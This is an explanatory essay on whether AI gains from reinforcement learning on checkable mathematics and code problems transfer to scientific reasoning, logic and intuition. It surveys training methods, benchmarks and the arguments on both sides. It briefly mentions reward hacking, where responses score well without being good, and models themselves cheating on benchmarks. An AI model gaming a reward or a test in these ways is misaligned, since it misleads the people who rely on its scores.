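# Whether gains in AI agents and reasoning carry over to general scientific reasoning, logic and intuition

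## What is in dispute

Since late 2024, AI systems have improved quickly at mathematics, writing software and long computer tasks. Developers achieved much of this improvement by having models practise on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about how far the gains extend to abilities that are harder to check, such as working out why an experiment failed, drawing valid conclusions in an unfamiliar subject, or sensing which idea deserves a year of work. Some think one general ability is improving. Others see a set of separately trained skills, or a broad range of abilities that developers have to add one task at a time. Much of the disagreement stems from how developers build these systems.

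### How developers build a current system

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting text from a very large collection. This stage takes most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives unusually full figures. The largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages.

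Leading developers now add a stage called mid-training, which keeps the pretraining objective but uses more carefully chosen material. K2-Horizon's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion more tokens, including long documents, worked reasoning and records of software agents at work. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that ordinary pretraining text contains almost no records of agents at work.

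Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. The developer supplies prompts and good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score can come from a second model that has learned people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a fixed program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists unit tests for code, answer checkers and theorem provers as the common kinds. Developers use RLVR to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

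The order of training stages varies. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes another open model, trained first by supervised fine-tuning, then on preferences, then by reinforcement learning. The K2-Horizon team used reinforcement learning to train five separate experts (for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions or abstaining), averaged their weights into one model, and fine-tuned that model last.

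A finished model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that supplies tools, memory and instructions (the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this scaffolding). The harness runs the model's commands, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. A model that completes tasks this way is an agent. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. The K2-Horizon team found that their merged model had trouble with unfamiliar harness formats, and used the last round of fine-tuning partly to fix this.

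### One problem through one update

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has described RLVR in enough detail to follow a single problem through it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report on R1-Zero, a model that went from pretraining straight to reinforcement learning. One problem they print asks for the sum of the real solutions of

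√(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1.

The model writes sixteen separate attempts, each ending with an answer in a fixed place. In a natural attempt, it squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation and adds the four roots, which gives 0. This is wrong because squaring introduces false solutions, and three of the four roots don't satisfy the original equation. In a better attempt, it substitutes y for √(a + x), finds that y² − x² = x + y, and deduces that y = x + 1. Only one solution is valid, so the sum is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2.

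A program compares each final answer with the stored one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (R1-Zero also earned a reward for keeping to the required layout, which makes no difference if all sixteen attempts comply.) Suppose that four of the sixteen are right. The average reward is then 0.25, and the method converts each reward into an "advantage", its distance from the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

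where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i. The right attempts come out at about +1.7 and the wrong ones at about −0.6. The update then changes the weights so that the tokens in the right attempts become slightly more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones slightly less. A cap limits how far one update can shift these probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift from an earlier copy of the model.

R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, its average success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts also grew much longer and included more checking and backtracking, although the reward did not depend on either change.

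The reward depends only on the final answer, so a flawed derivation that happens to reach the right expression gets the same reward as a sound one. When all sixteen attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *VeriGate* (2026) proposes a second source of reward for this case. The model also learns nothing when all sixteen attempts succeed. RLVR in this form therefore works only on problems that the model already solves some of the time, which is one reason researchers argue over whether it adds ability or makes existing ability more dependable.

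### Why mathematics and code suit the method

Training R1-Zero required more than five million checks (10,400 steps of 512 attempts each). Checks at that scale must be fast and take little compute, and they must be hard to pass without solving the problem. Mathematics problems with a single answer allow such checks, as do programming problems with test cases.

Slow evaluation alone can make a task impractical for reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues used little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long, and their final model, R1, improved little there over its predecessor. Developers have since applied the method to a wider range of tasks. The K2-Horizon experts were trained in sandboxes, with search engines and with simulated users, and a verifier scored each outcome.

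Reliable scoring is harder to achieve. When a learned model scores the responses, training tends to produce responses that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Guo and colleagues avoided learned scorers for reasoning problems for this reason. For tasks without a reliable signal, such as writing, they relied on human annotation and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

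Answers to science exam questions are easy to check. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trains models on multiple-choice science questions by comparing the chosen letter with the correct one. Most scientific questions, such as why a drug works in mice but fails in people, have no stored answer to compare against. An experiment may take months, its result may fit several explanations, and a negative result may only mean that a reagent had gone off. Nobody can run five million such checks. Researchers must also choose which problems to work on. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* made this point in 2025, noting that tests mostly set discrete problems with known answers, while people often don't know whether a problem has a solution and have to judge when to give up.

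K2-Horizon's results fit this pattern. Its largest model ranks first or second on most agent and coding benchmarks (standard tests) against four open models of about the same date. Its developers name expert-level scientific reasoning as its main gap, even though one of their five experts trained on scientific reasoning. But this is only one model, and the gap could come from its size or knowledge as much as from the training method.

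### What "general" could mean

The simplest meaning of "general" is breadth, where the system performs well on many kinds of task. A second is transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another. A third is efficiency, where the system learns a new task from little experience. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence in roughly this way. These properties don't always occur together. A model trained separately on ten thousand tasks would have breadth without any transfer, and it might need as much training for the next task as for the first.

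Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, make a similar distinction between systems that can do tasks and systems that can learn them. They also ask whether the tasks in question are all tasks, all important tasks, or all tasks that humans can do. They argue that even humans are not general, and only look general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, who plays badly compared with an ordinary computer program. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has replied that the brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of any of these. The dispute over scientific reasoning does not depend on who is right, since it concerns a much smaller range of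 tasks than everything computable.

The sense of "carry over" that matters most in this dispute is transfer, which can be strong for some tasks and nearly absent for others. During DeepSeek's development of R1, one round of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the model's score on the AIME math competition from 59.0% to 74.0%, but its score on a test of following instructions exactly rose only from 71.7% to 72.0%.

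Whether a success counts as transfer depends on what the model was trained on. A task is in distribution if it resembles the training material and out of distribution otherwise. Outsiders often cannot tell which a task is, because the training text runs to trillions of tokens and much of it is undisclosed.

A model is called jagged when it performs at expert level on some tasks but fails at others that most people find easy. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose measuring jaggedness by converting each of a model's scores to standard deviations above or below the human average, then taking the spread of those values. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the expert average in contest mathematics and 1.02 below the human average on ARC's visual puzzles, a spread of 1.50. The spread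 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 0.91, mostly because its puzzle score was higher.

Two benchmarks give a very limited profile, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration. A smaller spread would not settle the dispute either, because training on puzzles could shrink it just as much as a growth in general ability. Morris and colleagues suggest that RLVR may itself increase jaggedness, because it pushes a model towards specific goals, but they do not test the idea.

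### Logic, scientific reasoning and intuition

Logic is the ability to draw valid inferences regardless of their content. If all blickets are daxes and no daxes are wugs, then no blickets are wugs, even though the words mean nothing. Someone who can do this only with familiar words is relying on knowledge of the subject.

Scientific reasoning means forming, testing and revising explanations. It uses logic, but it must also deal with noisy, incomplete or misleading evidence, and its conclusions stay open to correction. Intuition is fast judgement of what is likely or promising, made before working the matter through. Researchers often call it taste, meaning the ability to judge which questions, ideas and results are worth pursuing before testing them.

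Solving the equation above takes logic and intuition. Recognizing that squaring can introduce false solutions is logic. Trying y = √(a + x) without knowing whether it will help is a modest form of intuition, and RLVR can reward it indirectly because attempts that include a good hunch succeed more often. The problem requires little scientific reasoning, because someone else posed it and already knew it had an answer. RLVR could therefore improve a model's hunches about algebra, but that would not show whether its hunches about cell biology are any better.

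### Deep and contingent explanations

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, so a single statistical dimension, called a general factor, accounts for much of the variation in their scores. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives two possible reasons. The deep explanation is that one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. The contingent explanation is that there are many separate abilities, each of which needs its own work, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once.

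Gains in AI have sometimes stayed within one task and sometimes carried over to others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Developers trained early large language models only to predict largely unselected web text, yet the models overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

Current systems combine pretraining, the method behind language models, with RLVR, which is closer to AlphaGo's method but rewards a correct answer instead of a won game. So neither precedent settles what to expect. Epoch AI counts developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments as evidence for the contingent side, and K2-Horizon's five experts are an example of the same practice. But as Epoch also acknowledges, developers could be spending this way even if reinforcement learning transfers very well. Separate training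 runs may be easier to manage.

### Three positions

The first position is that training on checkable problems strengthens a general ability to reason, so scientific reasoning and judgement will improve too. The second is that this training builds separate skills for checkable tasks, and that these skills help little with other tasks. The third is that the skills may well be separate, but developers can cover so many tasks in training that the result will work much like a general ability.

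High scores on well-known benchmarks are consistent with all three views. Tasks that no developer has prepared for, such as an unfamiliar puzzle or a long assignment outside software, are a better test. If the gains are general, new models should improve on these tasks anyway and need less and less experience to learn them, and a model trained only on mathematics and code should do better on them than the same model without that training. Those who think the gains are narrow, or that developers have to pay for breadth by training on more kinds of task, expect little of this. These two views differ on what happens once a developer decides to train for the task. If developers can pay for breadth, the weakness should soon disappear when they spend the money. If the gains are narrow, it should persist wherever nobody can build a good way to check the answers, above all in results from the empirical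 sciences and in judgements about which research is worth doing.

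## The case that the gains are general

The argument that the gains are general rests on four premises. A single model, built by one method, now performs at expert level in many fields. Reasoning training instils habits that aren't specific to any subject, such as splitting a problem up, checking a step and abandoning an approach that isn't working. Models have done well on tests written after their training ended, including some meant to defeat them. And sceptics have repeatedly named limits that AI later passed.

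### One method in many fields

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. It solved five of the six problems under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists hired by OpenAI graded each proof and agreed on 35 points out of 42. IMO coordinators gave the same score to a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model.

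OpenAI's researchers cared more about the method they used at the Olympiad than about the medal. DeepMind had reached silver in 2024 with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which combined a language model with classic search algorithms (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI's team of three said that it had built nothing specifically for the Olympiad. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Noam Brown contrasted the project with his years of work on poker and the board game Diplomacy, when he built systems that could do only one task. His colleague Alexander Wei said they avoided Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, because informal reasoning can be applied to much more of the world than people can formalise. Another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, said that the same reinforcement learning system had helped to train two other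 products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*, these were ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest after writing code for nearly ten hours.

This is a claim about techniques rather than transfer. When the interviewer asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else, Wei didn't say yes, but said the team had developed general techniques for reinforcement learning and was excited to use them in other domains. Brown added that building them into OpenAI's other models would take time. He also wrote, in a post reproduced in the round-up *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), that the preparation had included collecting and training on high-quality mathematics data. So the Olympiad result supports the idea that one method can work in several fields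 if developers apply it to each, but it doesn't show that practice at proofs makes a model better at chemistry. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, complained at the time that nobody had yet seen direct evidence of the model's generality, and OpenAI withheld the details that might have provided it.

A broader version of the premise appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued that current language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. As Johnson reports for the university, they define general intelligence as breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning) together with depth (strong performance within them). They then sort the evidence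 into three tiers, much as one might judge a person:

- The Turing-test tier asks for basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier asks for gold-medal Olympiad results, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier asks for revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and his colleagues hold that the best models meet the first two tiers, and that few humans meet the last. A reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that they treat general intelligence and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing, and doubts that they asked the right question. A more direct difficulty for the dispute over transfer is that a model can have both breadth and depth without carrying over what it learns in one field to another. Chen and his colleagues could therefore be entirely right and still leave open whether models will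 learn the next field easily.

### Habits that belong to no subject

The second premise is that the training teaches habits that are useful outside mathematics. R1-Zero checked its work and backtracked more as its training went on, although nobody rewarded it for either. Checking a step is as useful in reading a drug trial as in algebra. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of OpenAI's team, described the Olympiad model as trying different strategies, making observations from examples and testing hypotheses, a description that also fits laboratory work.

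The team was especially struck by the model's response to problem six, which it failed to solve. After a great deal of computation, it returned "no answer" instead of a plausible false proof. Wei counted this behaviour among the early signs that the research was worth pursuing. Brown told a similar story about a Stanford mathematician who sends him the same hard problem whenever OpenAI releases a reasoning model. The new model couldn't solve it either, but unlike earlier models it reported that it couldn't. This behaviour would matter in any science, because researchers often have to decide when to give up on a problem. Both examples come from mathematics, though, and the case for general gains requires the behaviour to appear in other fields too.

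Developers had earlier fine-tuned models to follow instructions, and the result generalised to almost everything users ask for. This was a good precedent for reasoning. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers and research organisation, many in the industry hoped in early 2025 that reasoning would also spread from mathematics and code to messier work. It mostly did not that year. Reasoning models became much better at mathematics, logic and coding but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that this limited spread had basically ruled out one route to very rapid progress.

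Agents had begun to look more capable by January 2026, but 80,000 Hours attributes this to Anthropic training its models directly on agent tasks. That is an inference, since developers rarely publish what they train on. Booking a flight also requires skills other than reasoning, such as navigating a website, so a failure may not reflect poor reasoning.

80,000 Hours, drawing on Toby Ord's analysis of public figures, also attributes more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement to spending longer thinking about each question. This could mean that learned skill matters less. A supporter can reply that using extra time well is itself the general skill, because a model that cannot detect its own mistakes gains little from more time. But Wei himself thought that the models did better on problems with many small steps than on those that need a sudden insight, and that this was why they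 still failed at hard combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). His description suggests that persistence and care may carry over more than intuition does.

### Problems that nobody had seen

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a problem written after its training ended. OpenAI gave its model the 2025 problems only after the contestants sat the exam.

Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist, had worked for several weeks on an open question about directed Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that follow one-way links, visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Knuth (2026), in *Claude's Cycles*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, solved it. Claude needed some help, and cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai* mentions restarts after random errors, repeated reminders to record progress,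 and a later stage where Claude got stuck. Newer models also score much higher on the ARC puzzles, which Chollet designed so that preparation would help little.

New problems can still be of a familiar kind. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything a system had managed, so the contest had little chance of revealing a new ability. Greg Burnham, who had published his expectations in advance, noted that more than 15% of human contestants solved problem three, the highest share for a third problem in ten years. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that format matters, since a team of students would also score far higher if its members could work on each problem together and submit only their best solution, or withdraw quietly after a bad day. OpenAI ran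 parallel computation, and Google gave Gemini a curated set of worked solutions and some general hints. The proofs are still correct, but while an unseen Olympiad problem helps rule out memorised answers, it is much weaker evidence of how a model would do in a subject it never practised.

### The sceptics' record

Few forecasters expected Olympiad gold so soon. In July 2021 the median forecast was 2043, and by July 2024 it was 2026. In 2021 Wei, then a doctoral student, predicted that by July 2025 AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier benchmark, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. A month before the contest, Tao said that Olympiad problems were still too hard for AI, partly because nobody could hire enough people to grade practice proofs. Prediction markets put the chance of gold in 2025 below 20%, although their criteria were slightly stricter than those OpenAI met.

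Experts also underestimated AI progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a survey from November and December 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Institute concludes that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. It had earlier found the same error for MATH, MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

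The programming figure is less dramatic than it looks. According to a comment beneath the Institute's post, the hard set held only 15 problems, so the gap between forecast and result is about three problems. Developers have also concentrated their training on coding, so the result is better evidence of the speed of progress than of its breadth. The same panel has since made forecasts that supporters would expect to prove too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives even odds that by 2030 a model will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

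Some sceptics have publicly changed their minds, which carries more weight because they had something to lose by doing so. In March 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet, at odds of 3 to 1, that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts'. He now expects to lose, according to a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). Knuth tested ChatGPT in April 2023 and concluded that it was "studying the task of how to fake it", but in the opening paragraph of *Claude's Cycles* he wrote that he would have to revise his opinions. COMBINE Lab's *A skeptic's guide to generative AI coding* (2026) describes a series of small successes with AI, after its author, who teaches at the University of Maryland, had seen early models fail his course projects or pass them with embarrassing code.

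These people know mathematics and programming well, so their change of mind is good evidence that AI went further in those fields than they thought possible. A similar change of mind from a field biologist or a historian would be stronger evidence that the gains are general. Litt also still sees limits. In *Daniel Litt*, Li and Litt (September 2026) discussed models that can combine known techniques and search enormous spaces but struggle with intuition, theory building and finding the right questions.

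Optimists have also had to revise their forecasts. During 2025, the Metaculus forecast for strong artificial general intelligence moved from July 2031 to November 2033, while gains in mathematics and code did not spread to other fields as hoped. The record gives good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI cannot do, and some reason to distrust confident extrapolation.

### The same method with data from every field

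The main objection is that training a model by a single method on data from every field would produce much the same results whether or not any general ability existed. The model would lead in many fields because developers had supplied material for each, and it would pass the limits sceptics had set as developers turned to them. One commenter in the 2025 round-up said that AI will solve any problem people focus on deeply enough, and that the question is whether the solution carries over to other domains. Exams are a fair guide to a person's wider competence partly because nobody has time to prepare for all of them, but developers can come much closer with a model. Even for people, exam results are a limited guide. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalled that he arrived at Cambridge with an Olympiad gold medal and was in no position to help any of the researchers there.

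Supporters can reply that people also need material from every field. Chemists have to study chemistry, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence. Supporters can also point to the Olympiad, where language models built with largely general methods overtook DeepMind's specialised systems within a year. If skills were wholly separate, the specialised systems might have kept their lead for longer. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the newer models also had curated mathematics data and probably far more computing power.

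Chen and his colleagues also reply that humans are uneven too, since people have false memories and cognitive biases, and no individual masters every subject. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, recounts another of their points, that definitions requiring "almost all tasks a human can do" don't specify which human. No person would meet a standard that combined the best expert in every field. Duraisamy had long called general intelligence a distraction and now admits that he was wrong, although he keeps "jagged" in his own label. He also thinks that the largest gains often come from the software around the model, which complicates any claim about the model alone.

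The comparison with humans shows that reasoning can be general without being perfect, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why models' abilities are so uneven. A mathematician who knows no chemistry can usually learn some, and rarely fails at tasks most people find easy, whereas a model with uneven abilities does fail at such tasks.

### What should happen in fields nobody trained on

If the gains are general, models should also improve in subjects for which no developer has built practice problems, roughly in line with their gains in mathematics and code. For example, a model that has learned to return "no answer" when asked for an impossible proof should also become more likely to report that a set of field notes cannot settle a question in ecology.

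Even if the gains are general, they may reach some areas later than others. A model cannot reason about facts it has never encountered, and it cannot do physical work. Wei expected models to do well on the written problems in the Physics Olympiad but to take longer to handle the experimental section. He also stressed that an Olympiad problem takes a gifted student about an hour and a half, while a research breakthrough takes around 1,500 hours. Brown accepted that posing good questions was still a challenge for models but saw no fundamental barrier. Tworek was more modest about the model that followed, saying in The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher reveals details of new AI model with potential performance leap* that it would fix "just some" of the limitations of current language models.

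The strongest evidence against this view would be a weakness that persists while models improve at mathematics and code over several generations, then disappears as soon as a developer trains on it. If 80,000 Hours is right about why agents improved, agents' trouble with booking flights and organising events was an early example.

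## The case that the gains are narrow

People who think the gains are narrow accept most of the results described so far, but they think heavy practice on similar tasks can produce such results and still leave a model little better at anything else. Some argue from a definition of intelligence, and others from how AI companies spend money, the ways a benchmark score can rise, or the kinds of mistakes models make. Results from 2026 have weakened some of these arguments much more than others.

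### Skill that developers can buy

In 2019 Chollet objected to the usual practice of comparing AI with people by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. Skill depends heavily on what a system knows at the start and how much practice it gets. ARC Prize, the foundation behind his puzzles, says that developers with unlimited training data can "buy" levels of skill. The resulting score is a poor guide to how the system would cope with something new.

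Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. In words, a system's intelligence is its efficiency at learning new skills across some range of tasks, allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. The full definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In outline, it comes to this:

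intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Skill is the level the system reaches on a task. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that training did not supply, from 0 if training supplied all of it to 1 if it supplied none. Priors are the relevant information the system had before it began learning the task, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning.

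To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose two systems both reach a skill level of 1. The first learns from a handful of examples, so the difficulty is 0.8 and priors plus experience total 10 units, giving 0.08. The second practises on thousands of close variants, so the difficulty is only 0.1 and the total is 1,000 units, giving 0.0001. Although the systems are equally skilled, the second system's intelligence on this measure is 1/800 of the first's. Practice lowers the result both by making the task less new and by adding to experience.

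Nobody can calculate this for a real model, because there is no general way to find the shortest program and developers keep much of their training data secret. The definition is mainly useful as advice on designing tests, which should need little background knowledge and be hard to practise for.

Chollet's measure may also leave out part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. In practice, a hospital that wants to know why a drug failed won't care whether the model that found the reason had read a million papers first. But efficient learning does matter when the answer depends on something the papers don't cover, as it often does in research.

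In a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet still held that large-scale pretraining had reached a plateau on true generalisation. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out, launched in 2026, when the best models scored below 1%. Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. About six months later, in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's memory features, and 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness. With OpenAI's features, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency.

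This is a serious setback for Chollet's argument, because he helped design the test around his own definition. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the foundation's president calling Astra a step change in how efficiently a model learns to solve new environments. But ARC Prize counted only the actions inside each game, while the formula also counts what the model learned beforehand. Outsiders don't know how much Astra practised on similar games, and Chollet warned in February that scores would rise fast if large developers targeted the benchmark.

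Other models' scores give his side some support. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on the original ARC puzzles, and they are close on the second set (83.9% and 81.7%). On the games, Sonnet scores 72% and Inkling under 3%. The two models may have run in different harnesses, and long games also test memory. Even so, little of Inkling's skill at the earlier puzzles carried over to the games.

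### What developers pay for

AI companies buy training environments from a chain of suppliers, including environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this spending is hard to reconcile with the belief that human-like AI is near. Office workers don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might one day need. If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, teaching them each program in advance is pointless, and if they won't, general intelligence isn't imminent.

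Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares current training to the expert systems of the 1980s, in which programmers encoded specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. Companies now pay doctors and PhDs to write questions, answers and worked reasoning for models to imitate. Millidge takes the need for so much expert material as a sign that the models still lack the core of learning. Patel sees the same lack in robotics. People quickly learn to do useful work with existing robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough, yet developers still have to gather data in a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes.

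Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches machine learning, describes similar work in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. To make a model good at one programming language or one area of finance, a company's researchers may have to find or generate a lot of data on that subject, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. Training a model to use a browser takes even more work, because developers must build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. Ng points out that a typical person has read far less text and had far less of this practice, but can handle a much wider range of tasks.

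Some people who expect very fast progress reply that the clumsy training is only a means of building an automated AI researcher, and that millions of copies of it will then work out how to learn from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have struggled with for most of a century. He also notes that an automated AI researcher would not need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, so the companies' purchases suggest that they expect models to keep learning poorly on the job.

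The other reply is that even if a model could pick up a skill on the job, teaching it once in training would cost less than having every copy learn it again for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks that most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. He tells of a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel answers that nobody can afford to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, whereas a new technician would learn from a few corrections.

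The macrophage story is the part of Patel's case most relevant to science, and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results don't refute it, because Astra learned the rules of closed games within a session, while a technician has to remember for months what she learns in a laboratory where nobody has written down the rules.

The argument is weakest where it infers what models can do from what companies buy. As Epoch AI noted, developers might pay for specialised environments even if reinforcement learning transferred very well. Suppose practice with browsers alone brought a model to 80% success with spreadsheets. That would be strong transfer, but a bank needs something closer to 99%, so the developer would still buy the spreadsheet environment. The spending therefore shows that transfer falls short of what customers want, but there could still be a good deal of it. Patel also compares models with a human learner,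 and a model could gain in general ability for years without learning as a person does.

Patel also points to the models' limited usefulness to companies. He thinks the models still lack abilities that most jobs require. He doesn't accept that firms are simply slow to adopt new technology, because they hire skilled newcomers all the time and a model could read a firm's entire message history in minutes.

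Patel also answers the charge that sceptics keep moving the goalposts. He admits that it is often fair, but says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have felt certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It didn't, and he concludes that jobs involve more than he had realised. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but a sceptic can make the same argument after every success, so it needs a forecast that could fail. Patel gives one. By 2030 he expects significant progress on learning from experience and revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but he doesn't expect AI to have automated all knowledge work.

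### Five reasons for a rising score

Gavin Leech, who writes a yearly review of research on AI safety, asked at the end of 2025 how much of the apparent progress was real. He called it an unknown mixture of five things:

- a real increase in general ability
- hidden contamination, when test questions or close copies of them end up in the training data
- tuning to benchmarks, so that a model masters a small set of fixed examples
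- narrow training, in which reinforcement learning perfects a few useful tasks without deeper generalisation
- cheating by people

Leech thought it reasonable to give each a fifth of the credit, though he had low confidence in the split. He added a small but growing share for cheating by the models themselves. On these figures, if a model's score rose from 40% to 70%, only six of the 30 points would reflect better general ability.

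An equal split is roughly what someone would guess if they couldn't tell the causes apart, so it is more useful as a checklist than as an estimate. The shares must also vary between tests. For example, contamination can't explain Claude's solution to Knuth's open problem, because there was no published answer to copy. Narrow training does produce useful skills, even if they don't carry over to other tasks.

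Reporting mistakes can distort scores even when nobody cheats. After Astra's launch, the magazine Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Within days, the score listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on FrontierMath (a set of very hard mathematics problems) went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. These changes were larger than many claimed advances.

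More broadly, Leech thought AI had become much more impressive in 2025 but that its usefulness hadn't grown as much. Models had improved at what developers trained them for, such as coding and vision, but not hugely at everything else. He thought this fitted a simple account in which training covers more and more kinds of task but doesn't make models generalise very far beyond them.

He also looked for evidence against his view and found some. Three composite measures, which he trusted more than single benchmarks, suggested that progress in 2025 was at least as fast as in any earlier year. One of them, which rates models on separate cognitive abilities, also showed that performance was becoming more uneven across abilities. Both can easily happen at once if developers concentrate on a few abilities. Results from 2026 have made contamination a less convincing explanation for the most impressive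 successes, but nobody has measured how much of the gains comes from other causes.

### Points and their neighbourhoods

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) thinks that language models can solve only problems whose solutions were in their training data, and problems very similar to those. In this view, their ability looks broad because people have a poor idea of what the training data contains.

Chen and his colleagues are among those who object that people are uneven too. Ruthenis's argument is meant to answer them. Someone who can solve one chemistry problem can usually solve another very like it. Ruthenis claims that models often can't, even when anybody able to do the first task could do the second. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has made a related point about skills that go together in people. If this is right, an exam designed for people will overestimate a model, because examiners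 assume that the questions they chose stand for many others.

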